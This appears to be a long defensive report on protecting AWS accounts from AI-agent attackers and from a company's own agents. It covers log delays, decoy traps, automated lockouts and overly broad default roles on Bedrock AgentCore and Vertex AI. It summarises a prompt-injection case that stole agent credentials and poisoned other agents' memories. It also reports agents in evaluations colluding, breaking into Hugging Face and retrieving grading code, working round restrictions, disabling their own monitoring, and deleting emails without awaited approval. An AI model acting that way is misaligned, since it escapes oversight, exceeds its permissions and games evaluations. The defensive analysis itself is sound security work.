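According to AWS's *Working with CloudTrail log files*, CloudTrail delivers logs an average of about five minutes after an API call, but AWS doesn't guarantee this. Cox (2023), in *How fast is CloudTrail today*, measured the delay in the accounts of Tracebit, a company that sells decoys for catching intruders. The average was about two and a half minutes, and 99% of records arrived within just over five minutes. Fewer than 1 in 3,000 took over ten minutes, but the slowest took more than 16 hours.

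The intruder that Brucato and Clark describe became an administrator in eight minutes. AWS takes about five minutes on average to deliver a log record, so even if the intruder's first call looked suspicious, defenders would have at most three minutes to detect it and respond. Elastic's *AWS Discovery API Calls via CLI from a Single Resource* describes a rule that runs every five minutes and detects bursts of inventory requests from one identity. A record that arrives at a random moment waits two and a half minutes on average for the next run, which leaves 30 seconds for somebody to read the alert, understand it and disable the key.

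Other attacks allow more time. In one attack recorded by MadPot, AWS's worldwide network of decoy servers, an agent found a fake server whose tools appeared to hand out cloud credentials. *AWS Caught an AI Agent Running a 94-Step Hack in 12.7 Minutes* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the agent tried the credentials within ten seconds and then performed 94 actions, about one every eight seconds. *Un agent IA a tenté de pirater un faux serveur d'AWS* (Boero, 2026) describes the agent as working almost alone. *AWS誘捕系統實測 AI Agent不到13分鐘狂飆94項入侵指令* (林, 2026) reports that when one way of moving the test data failed, the agent immediately tried another, using five ways in all.

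The table compares these cases, with D set at five minutes:

| Attack | Time from first call | Left for triage and containment |
|---|---|---|
| AWS's bucket case, first file copied | 2 min 53 s | None |
| Sysdig case, administrator rights | 8 min | 3 min |
| MadPot, all 94 actions | 12.7 min | 7.7 min |
| AWS's bucket case, first file deleted | 13 min 50 s | 8 min 50 s |
| Sygnia case, whole attack | 72 hours | Nearly 72 hours |

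In AWS's bucket case, a quick response to the first call could have prevented the deletion but not the theft. The 72 hours that Muncaster reports for the Sygnia case would have given even a slow team a chance to limit the damage, although individual thefts in that time may have been much faster. After becoming an administrator, Sysdig's intruder went on to issue new keys and run AI models, so a response after ten minutes would have been too late to protect the administrator role but could still have reduced the loss.

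Short attacks are no longer unusual. Adam Meyers of the security company CrowdStrike describes agentic attackers that complete full intrusions in minutes, with 26 tracked in 30 days (Nicole, 2026, *Agentic adversaries cut attacker intrusion times to minutes*). Outside help is also harder to get, which lengthens T and C for companies without their own responders. McCarthy and Ramati report that requests to Wiz's incident response team tripled in autumn 2026.

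A company can shorten D by sending logged events to EventBridge, an AWS service that can start an automated response without waiting for the log file to reach storage. But a program then has to choose the response, because waiting for a person would use up most of the time saved.

### Two intrusions in the log

Elastic Security Labs' *56 AWS API calls in 141 milliseconds* reconstructs the CyberStrikeAI intrusion from CloudTrail logs. The calls in the title came at a rate of almost 400 a second. A language model can't have read each answer before choosing the next call at that speed, so the framework must have sent a prepared batch. No defensive response to the first call could have stopped the last, even if AWS had delivered its log record within a second.

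Elastic used the same log to follow the intrusion through eight identities in four accounts and to build two detection rules. The five-minute delivery delay was too long to interrupt the burst, but the intrusion lasted 16 days, so the log arrived soon enough to support a response to almost everything that came later.

The security company Arctic Wolf investigated several attacks that used AntiFox, a fork of ARTEX. AWS refused some of the attackers' requests, but they read production secrets through others, according to eSecurity Planet's *AntiFox-Linked AWS Attacks Access Secrets Despite Blocked API Calls* (2026). Amazon said that its services had operated as designed, according to TechRadar's *AntiFox AI agents hijacked by hackers*.

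A series of refused calls followed by a successful read is easy to recognise afterwards. To prevent the read, a defender would have to see the refusals, understand them and disable the credential before the agent found a request that worked. An alert on refused calls is therefore most useful when the agent takes a long time to find a gap, which is also when the account's policies have few of them.

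CloudTrail would also have missed part of the activity because it took place inside companies' web servers. In some AntiFox attacks, the attackers first broke into these servers and searched application files for database passwords and other secrets. eSecurity Planet also links gaps in CloudTrail coverage to weaker detection, and Arctic Wolf recommends detailed logging to help detect suspicious access and unauthorised changes to stored data.

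### Noisy agents and false alarms

McCarthy and Ramati call the agentic attacks they have seen "far from stealthy". Wiz's existing rules caught the ARTEX-Harvester activity without having to recognise the framework behind it. Current agents tend to give themselves away in three ways:

- They send bursts of calls across many services, because a framework can run many requests at once.
- They collect many refusals, because trying an action is the quickest way to learn whether a credential allows it.
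- Their tools label their own work with words such as "pentest" and "recon", probably because developers built them for authorised testers, who need to find and remove what they leave behind.

None of these is proof of an attack. Elastic gives its burst rule a low severity and lists inventory scripts, monitoring systems and security scanners among the legitimate sources of such bursts. AWS CloudTrail Insights is more adaptive because it flags activity that differs significantly from an account's usual pattern. But customers have to turn it on, and it covers only management calls.

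False alarms matter because real intrusions are rare. Suppose a company has 2,000 identities, and a burst rule wrongly flags 1% of them each day. That is 20 false alarms a day, or 7,300 a year. If the rule also catches the company's one real intrusion that year, only 1 alert in 7,301 is genuine. An analyst who has dismissed thousands of false alarms may well dismiss the real one too.

Tracebit's *ARTEX keeps changing. It still hits canaries* makes a similar point with an intrusion in which an ARTEX agent produced 240 log events while attacking a web application. Those events were mixed in with everything else logged that hour, and somebody had to pick them out while the attack continued.

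The labels will probably be the first of these traits to disappear, because anyone who modifies an open-source framework can change them. Attackers already disguise simpler tools. *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys* (hrbrmstr, 2026) describes a script that identified itself as dozens or even hundreds of different web clients in each run. Refusals may also become rarer as models get better at predicting which actions will succeed.

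Bursts are harder for an attacker to give up because they make the attack fast. At one call a minute, an agent would need almost an hour to make the 56 calls that CyberStrikeAI made in 141 milliseconds. It might stay below a burst rule's threshold, but A in the timing condition would be much larger, and a human team would have time to respond to any other warning.

### Decoys

A decoy, also called a canary, is a credential, secret or other resource that no legitimate user or program needs, so anyone who uses it is probably an intruder or somebody making a mistake. Decoys therefore largely avoid false alarms. The more thoroughly an agent searches, the more likely it is to touch one.

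Decoys also work against simpler attackers. The script that hrbrmstr describes stole 53 decoy AWS credentials in six days and tried to use each one within ten seconds of stealing it, which identified the credential as stolen almost immediately.

Tracebit tested decoys against agents in 951 attacks on a realistic, deliberately vulnerable AWS environment. Of the agents that became administrators, 95.9% touched a decoy before their first critical action. Tracebit reports that agents took an average of 14 minutes to gain administrator rights, and that the median warning came eight minutes before the first critical action.

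Log delivery would have used up some of the defender's eight minutes. When Cox measured CloudTrail's delays, Tracebit's alerts depended on log files reaching S3. AWS's five-minute average delay would leave three minutes, and the average Cox measured would leave about five and a half. That is still better than the Sysdig timeline allows, because the alert names one identity and needs little investigation.

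A decoy alone doesn't stop an attack. Tracebit's *Making attacking agents pay* (2026) reports 773 further tests with seven models. In the baseline environment, which contained ordinary decoys, 70 of 71 agents reached at least one objective, such as reading protected data or gaining permissions, and 41 did so within five minutes. In those 41 runs, a defender who waited the average time for CloudTrail's records would have been too late to prevent the first loss.

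Tracebit then added nine kinds of trap to mislead the agent or waste its time, including fake reports, encrypted files and a very slow recovery service. With all nine in place, only 13 of 70 agents reached an objective, and none did within five minutes. One trap, a false penetration-test report that described the real targets as decoys, cut four models' successes from 39 out of 40 runs to 2 when used alone. Unlike most evidence about cloud defences, these results compare the same models in the same environment with and without the defence.

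In November, Tracebit repeated the test with AntiFox and all nine traps:

| Model | Median time to first decoy | Runs that reached an objective |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | 1 min 31 s | 1 of 10 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1 min 46 s | 2 of 10 |
| GLM-5.3 | 2 min 43 s | 5 of 9 |
| Kimi K3 | 3 min 54 s | 1 of 10 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 4 min 6 s | 2 of 10 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 12 min 36 s | 0 of 10 |

All 59 runs touched a decoy, but GPT-6 Astra, a much stronger attacker than GPT-5.6 Sol in AISI's tests, took at least three times as long as any other model to touch one. In the October tests, Astra had reached an objective in 8 of 10 runs despite all nine traps. The drop to zero with AntiFox is unlikely to be chance, so the framework around the model or a change in the test environment probably contributed. A company shouldn't assume that traps will reliably stop the strongest models.

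Tracebit has a commercial interest in these results and designed both the environment and the decoys, but it does report evidence against its own product. More capable models were harder to deceive, and Tracebit writes that some agents noticed the AWS environment was fake. It also expects future models to be trained on its research.

Knowing about decoys can also hinder an attacker, however. In the 951-run benchmark, telling agents that the environment might contain deception reduced full compromises from 20% to 3%. An agent that distrusts everything it finds may avoid real secrets as well as decoys.

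### Automated containment

If people are too slow, a program has to contain the intruder. AWS already does this in a limited way for access keys that become public, for example in a code repository. It attaches a quarantine policy that denies the IAM user a fixed list of actions, opens a support case, and notifies the customer.

AWS's current deny list has about 100 entries, including creating users, starting machines, reading files in S3 and running some AI models. It also covers changing a function's code, which is how Sysdig's intruder became an administrator. Today's policy would have blocked that change if AWS had found the key and attached the policy before the intruder made it.

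A quarantined key still works for any action that isn't on the blocked list. AWS says this avoids disrupting production systems that may depend on the key. Clark (2024), in *AWS Launches Improvements for Key Quarantine Policy*, writes that the policy can stop compromises before they happen but restricts only a limited set of actions, to which AWS had just added about 29. The policy also can't help until AWS notices the exposure, and a key stolen from a private system may never appear anywhere public. There appear to be no published figures on how often quarantine stops an intruder, whether human or AI.

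A company can go further and disable the key, but it risks locking out legitimate users. The risk is greatest with a rented machine, because the machine's application and a thief may both be using credentials from the same role, as the Cloud Security Alliance points out. AWS lets an administrator invalidate every session of a role that began before a given time. This stops both the thief and the application until they obtain new credentials, which the thief can also do if they still control the machine.

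Whether to automate a lockout depends on how trustworthy the alert is. Let p be the probability that an alert is genuine, L the loss that a lockout would prevent and K the cost of locking out a legitimate user. An automatic lockout is worthwhile on average if:

p × L > (1 − p) × K, or equivalently p > K / (K + L)

If a false lockout costs $20,000 and a real intrusion costs $2 million, locking out an identity is worthwhile when more than about 1% of alerts are genuine. The burst rule in the earlier example is far below that threshold, since only 1 in 7,301 of its alerts was genuine, and it would lock out 20 legitimate identities a day. Decoy alerts would be well above the threshold even if half of them were false alarms.

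Locking out one identity may not be enough, since the intruder Sysdig described used 19 principals. A company can prepare an SCP that denies everything in an account except to its responders, and attach it if an intruder has spread. This contains every identity the SCP covers, but it also interrupts all legitimate work that isn't exempt. Attaching it therefore requires stronger evidence than locking out one key, especially because an intruder could trigger it deliberately to cause disruption. Before automating either response, a company can run the program for a few weeks without the power to act and count the legitimate users it would have locked out.

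## Which controls hold when the agent is the organisation's own?

When a company runs an agent in its own cloud account, checks on who is calling and from where give little protection, because the company's agent should pass them. The company has to rely on limiting what the agent's identity can do. Researchers who tested Amazon's and Google's agent-hosting platforms found that the default identities had far more access than one agent needs.

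### A valid identity doing ordinary work

A company's own agent also makes calls that look like normal work. A burst of inventory requests may reveal an attacking framework, but a coding agent may send one whenever it starts a task.

An agent can also use an identity that nobody meant to give it. *Your Coding Agent Found Your AWS Credentials* (Smith, 2026) describes an engineer who was doing design work with an agent on a work laptop. The agent needed details of the company's AWS environment, and the engineer was already signed in to AWS, so the agent used the engineer's credentials. Giving the agent a narrow role of its own would not have limited its access, because it was using the engineer's credentials instead. The story comes from a customer of HYPR, which sells a product for this problem, but it is easy to believe, because an agent that can run commands on a laptop can normally use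 whatever the laptop's user has signed in to.

Written instructions are a weak substitute for permissions. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) describes how Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, asked an agent to suggest emails to delete but to wait for her approval. The agent had behaved well for weeks on a test inbox. On her much larger real inbox, it started deleting emails without approval, apparently because it lost the instruction while condensing the mail to fit the model's working memory. The article also cites a study from Northeastern University and Carnegie Mellon in which agents exceeded the authority their users had given them in 19.2% of runs.

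Small error rates add up over a long task. AWS's chief executive, Matt Garman, told customers that an agent with a 0.1% error rate would succeed only about 35% of the time over 1,000 steps (Mzekandaba, 2026, *AWS creates gateway to ‘trust’ AI agents*). If the errors are independent and any one of them makes the task fail, the figure is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. Withholding a permission has no such error rate, so AWS and the security training organisation SANS treat prompts as suggestions and default-deny as the real control (Pogorelec, 2026, *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control*).

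### The default role on Amazon's agent platform

The starter toolkit for Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, AWS's platform for hosting agents, sets up an agent and creates a role for it. Unit 42 found that this role had permissions across the whole account, when it should have covered only the agent's own resources. An agent with the role could read or alter other agents' memories, start other agents and download any container image in the account. A container image is a packaged copy of a program, often including its source code and settings.

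A caller needed a memory's identifier to access it. The same policy that gave the role access to the memories also let it download another agent's image, where Unit 42 found one such identifier. Keeping that identifier secret therefore didn't protect the memory.

The role could also run code in any of the account's code interpreters, the sandboxes in which agents execute programs. According to Sonrai Security's *AWS AgentCore*, the default interpreter has no AWS credentials, but customers can create interpreters that have their own roles. A role that can use every interpreter can therefore act with the permissions of any role attached to one, the same kind of link as in permission chaining.

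Unit 42 reported its findings on 17 November 2025 and published them in April 2026. AWS told Unit 42 that the automatically created roles "should never be used in a production system", and it added a warning to its documentation. IAM had applied the policy correctly, so a custom role would have prevented the problem. But the warning protects only people who read it and then write their own roles, and many will keep the default ones because they chose a starter toolkit to avoid that work.

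### AgentCorruption

In October 2026, the security company Zenity disclosed a related weakness in AgentCore, which it calls AgentCorruption. Zenity Labs' *Security Research* reports that a single prompt to a public-facing agent exposed the agent's metadata service, cloud identity and container image. According to Zenity, one prompt was enough to take over all the AgentCore agents in the same account and region.

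*AgentCorruption* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that researchers used an agent's default role to read private conversations, start internal agents, and obtain source code and the keys to connected services. Two faults together made this possible. The agent could reach its own metadata service and pass the credentials it found there to a stranger who asked, and its default role covered every AgentCore resource in the region.

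AgentCore runs each agent in its own small virtual machine. This separation didn't contain the attack, because the stolen credential worked outside the machine and gave access to the other agents through AWS's ordinary interface. A separate machine for each agent protects little if the agents' roles can reach one another's data.

Cornelißen gives Zenity's timeline:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 25 December 2025 | Zenity reports the access to the metadata service |
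| 12 January 2026 | Zenity reports the broad default role |
| 14 February 2026 | AgentCore now uses only version 2 of the metadata service, and newly deployed agents start with it |
| 12 April 2026 | AWS closes the first report as "informative" |
| 22 June 2026 | Zenity finds the role's permissions unchanged |
| 29 September 2026 | Zenity finds the role much narrower |

The role therefore stayed broad for between 161 and 260 days after Zenity reported it. By the end of September, it could no longer start other agents, read private conversations or get secrets from Secrets Manager. AWS says the research showed "expected and documented behavior" and doesn't regard it as a vulnerability. But it then removed much of the access, which suggests that most agents didn't need it.

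The February change made the credentials harder to steal, but an agent that can run its own commands on the machine could still get them. A network condition could have stopped the researchers from using the credentials on their own computer, but it would not have stopped the manipulated agent from making the same calls from inside the approved network.

The researchers also planted instructions in the long-term memory of other agents. Stolen credentials expire within hours, but an altered memory keeps influencing its agent until someone removes the change. Revoking sessions alone would leave the altered memory in place. Preventing the attack requires that only the agent that uses a memory can write to it.

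Zenity's researchers built the agent they attacked, so their work shows what the defaults allowed but not how many companies were exposed. Other AgentCore flaws from the same year give some idea of how often its outer checks fail. Mascellino (2026), in *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Flaws Could Expose AWS Credentials*, reports flaws in AgentCore's development kit that could let attackers run commands in agents' sandboxes and reach AWS credentials.

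AWS (2026) fixed another flaw by 31 July, in the part of AgentCore that runs an agent's tools. The service accepted tool requests from callers that it should have rejected. AWS says the possible harm was limited to the tools the customer had set up, so a narrow set of tools limited the harm even though the service's check on requests had failed.

### Google's Vertex AI

Google's Vertex AI had a similar default. Its agents ran under a service agent, an identity that Google creates and manages. In a test described in *Double Agents*, Unit 42 deployed a malicious agent that retrieved the service agent's credentials. Those credentials let Unit 42 read every storage bucket in the customer's project and download private container images belonging to Google, which an ordinary user couldn't open.

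Several other boundaries held:

- The credentials carried broad scopes, which set the Google services a token may be used for, and these included Gmail and Google Drive. But the identity had no IAM permission for those services by default, so the scopes alone gave no access.
- Google refused Unit 42's attempt to read a restricted internal bucket.
- Google confirmed that the service agent could not alter the images it uses in production, so a compromised agent could not spread to other customers that way.

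Google has since changed the deployment process and now documents which identities Vertex AI uses and what they can access. It recommends that customers replace the default identity with their own service account, which can be limited to the permissions the agent needs. AWS gives the same advice about AgentCore. Both providers leave the most effective fix to the customer, although AWS has also narrowed its default permissions.

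### Agents that worked round restrictions unprompted

Zenity and Unit 42 deliberately made agents misbehave, but agents have also got past restrictions without an attacker. During a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (METR, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had communicated on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored.

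Network isolation did not stop the agents from reaching one another or a real company outside. According to OpenAI, five agents also ran commands on its research computers and retrieved private grading code. Limiting each agent separately would have addressed only part of the problem, because these five built on other agents' work.

*Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Anthropic's model Claude took unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies. In most cases, Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Without that access, a model can't reach real websites, so the control doesn't depend on how the model responds to a restriction. OpenAI reported in October that agents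 had weakened its safety monitoring, according to ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*.

A partial restriction on internet access is harder to get right. Zenity Labs describes groups of rogue agents that bypassed their sandboxes' restrictions by abusing public web scanners, which visit websites on a user's behalf. A list of approved destinations has to leave out services that will fetch pages for anyone.

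### A role for each agent and a policy for each task

Giving each agent a role that covered only its own resources would have confined most of the damage in the AgentCore research to one agent. Separate roles also make the log clearer, because an agent's calls no longer look like those of a developer or another agent. According to KBY Technologies' *AWS IAM for Agents, Bedrock Gateway and Greenlight*, AWS previewed identities for individual agents in December 2026. This should make separation easier, though an agent with its own identity is still dangerous if its policy is broad.

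Even a well-written role is often too broad for a single task. Suppose a support agent looks up files for 5,000 customers. Its role must cover all 5,000 folders, because nobody knows who will write in next. When customer 217 opens a ticket, the ticket system can request temporary credentials for the role with a session policy that covers only that customer's folder:

- A (the role's policy) = {read folder 1, ..., read folder 5,000}
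- T (the session policy) = {read folder 217, delete folder 217}
- what the session can do = A ∩ T = {read folder 217}

The session policy mistakenly includes deletion, but the role doesn't allow it, so the mistake has no effect. If the customer's message contains planted instructions, the agent can expose the files of only one customer instead of 5,000.

The protection depends on who requests the credentials. An agent that can assume the role itself can request a session without the extra policy. Only the ticket system should therefore be able to assume the role, and it should give the agent only the reduced credentials. The agent's machine also mustn't offer the full role's credentials through its metadata service, or the agent could use those instead.

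Session policies don't help much with open-ended work. A coding agent looking for the cause of a fault may not know which resources it needs until it has looked at several. If the company guesses too narrowly which resources to allow, the agent will keep being denied access and somebody will be tempted to widen the policy permanently.

### A separate account, and approval for what can't be undone

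The AgentCorruption attack did not extend beyond the account. A company that keeps its public agents in one account and its internal agents in another would have lost only the public ones, unless it had given those agents access to the internal account. Both accounts normally have to allow a request between them, so an overly broad role in one isn't enough to reach the other.

Organisation-wide deny rules also work better when agents have a separate account. In a shared account, these rules tend to gain exemptions because developers and administrators sometimes need the forbidden actions. Fewer people need those actions in an account used only for agents, so the company can forbid creating users, changing roles or opening storage to outsiders with almost no exceptions.

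Companies commonly ask a person to approve actions that are part of the agent's job but could do serious harm if it gets them wrong. *AWS greenlights autonomous AI agents to take control* (Wheatley, 2026) notes that many users feel this defeats the purpose of automation, since the agent keeps waiting for somebody. Approving actions repeatedly also wears people out. *Why Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Oversight Is Failing* (Hembree, 2026) reports that oversight breaks down under repetition, and quotes Amazon's top security engineer: "humans are not terribly consistent".

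Approval is more likely to work if requests are rare. If an agent makes 400 calls a day and a person needs 30 seconds to judge each one, checking them all takes three hours and 20 minutes, and by the end the person is probably approving calls without reading them. If only four of those calls are irreversible, such as deleting a database or sending money, checking just those four takes two minutes.

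The agent must also be unable to act without the approval. Yue had told the agent to wait, but it still had permission to delete. In a cloud account, the company can leave the permission out of the agent's role and give it to a separate program that acts only after a person has agreed. Backups that the agent can't delete also help, because they make some otherwise irreversible actions reversible and leave people fewer actions to check.

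### A gateway controls only its own route

AWS and other companies sell controls that sit between an agent and its tools. AWS's *Latest AgentCore innovations help customers build, deploy, and scale production-ready AI agents* (2025) announced one that runs outside the agent's code and blocks unauthorised actions. *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes Greenlight, which AWS previewed in December 2026. It turns a company's written rules into strict conditions and blocks tool calls that break them. Such a gateway is much stronger than a prompt because the agent can't edit a rule or get around it through argument.

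But a gateway can check only the calls that pass through it. An agent that can call AWS directly can bypass it, just as it can bypass a policy that recognises agents by a mark their tools add. CBINEWS's *AWS推出Greenlight* (2026) reports a similar limit in Greenlight's documentation: the permissions check covers the gateway the customer names but doesn't confirm that the agent can't reach another one.

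The company can fix this in IAM by giving the gateway's role, but not the agent's, permission to delete files. The agent then has to go through the gateway to delete anything. If both roles have that permission, the agent can bypass the gateway's rule. The company also has to keep other credentials away from the agent, since an engineer's login on the same laptop would let it bypass the gateway too.

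### Do agents need limits on sequences of actions?

Some specialists think ordinary identity controls are enough for agents if companies apply them strictly. The platform research supports this view. A narrow role would have prevented most of what Unit 42 and Zenity did on AgentCore, and a custom service account would have done the same on Vertex AI. Cornelißen considers only the first step of AgentCorruption new, where a sentence in a chat was enough, and says cloud teams have known the rest of the pattern for years.

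The opposing view is that an agent can do harm with permissions it needs. Suppose an agent answers questions from a company's business partners. It has to read customer records and send email to people outside the company. IAM allows both, and removing either permission would stop the work. If the agent reads a record and then emails it to the wrong person, IAM will allow both requests.

IAM can't tell this apart from proper use, because it judges each request without regard to what the agent did before:

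allowed = f(identity, action, resource, conditions)

A limit on sequences adds the history of the task, h:

allowed = f(identity, action, resource, conditions, h)

The rule could then forbid outside email for the rest of a task once the agent has read a customer record. The agent could still read records and send outside email, but not in the harmful order.

Testing such rules by hand is hard because an agent with ten tools can make five calls in 100,000 different sequences. Greenlight instead uses automated reasoning, the same family of methods that AWS uses to prove statements about policies. Frank Dickson, an analyst interviewed by CBINEWS, says that Greenlight searches every order of tool calls for one that breaks a rule, and lets rules depend on what has already happened in the task. *AWS Greenlight Gives Partners A Go At AI Agent Governance* (Millward, 2026) reports that Greenlight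 also looks for combinations of access that could allow an unintended action.

A proof of this kind is only as reliable as the rules and information behind it. Dickson points out that Greenlight accepts a tool's report of its own actions as true, so if an identity check wrongly returned "verified", Greenlight would rely on the error. A rule written for one spelling of a value doesn't cover other spellings, and some checks reach no conclusion. A language model drafts the rules from the company's documents, and the mathematics can show that the rules are consistent with one another but not that they match what the company wanted.

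History is also harder to track when several agents share a task. If one agent reads the record and asks a second agent to send the email, a rule that tracks only the first agent's actions won't apply. AWS warns that authority can expand unnoticed as agents delegate work to one another, even with role-based controls in place. Each handoff has to include the record of earlier actions and the limits the original user set.

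Stricter use of identities can solve part of this problem. The company could divide the job between an agent that reads records and an agent that sends email, and let only a few approved fields pass between them. Neither agent could then leak a whole record, so the company would need no rule about the order of their actions. This works well when the approved fields are simple, such as an order number and a delivery date. But if the email agent needs free text to write a useful answer, that text can contain a customer's private details, so somebody has to check the message's content as well as the sender's permissions.
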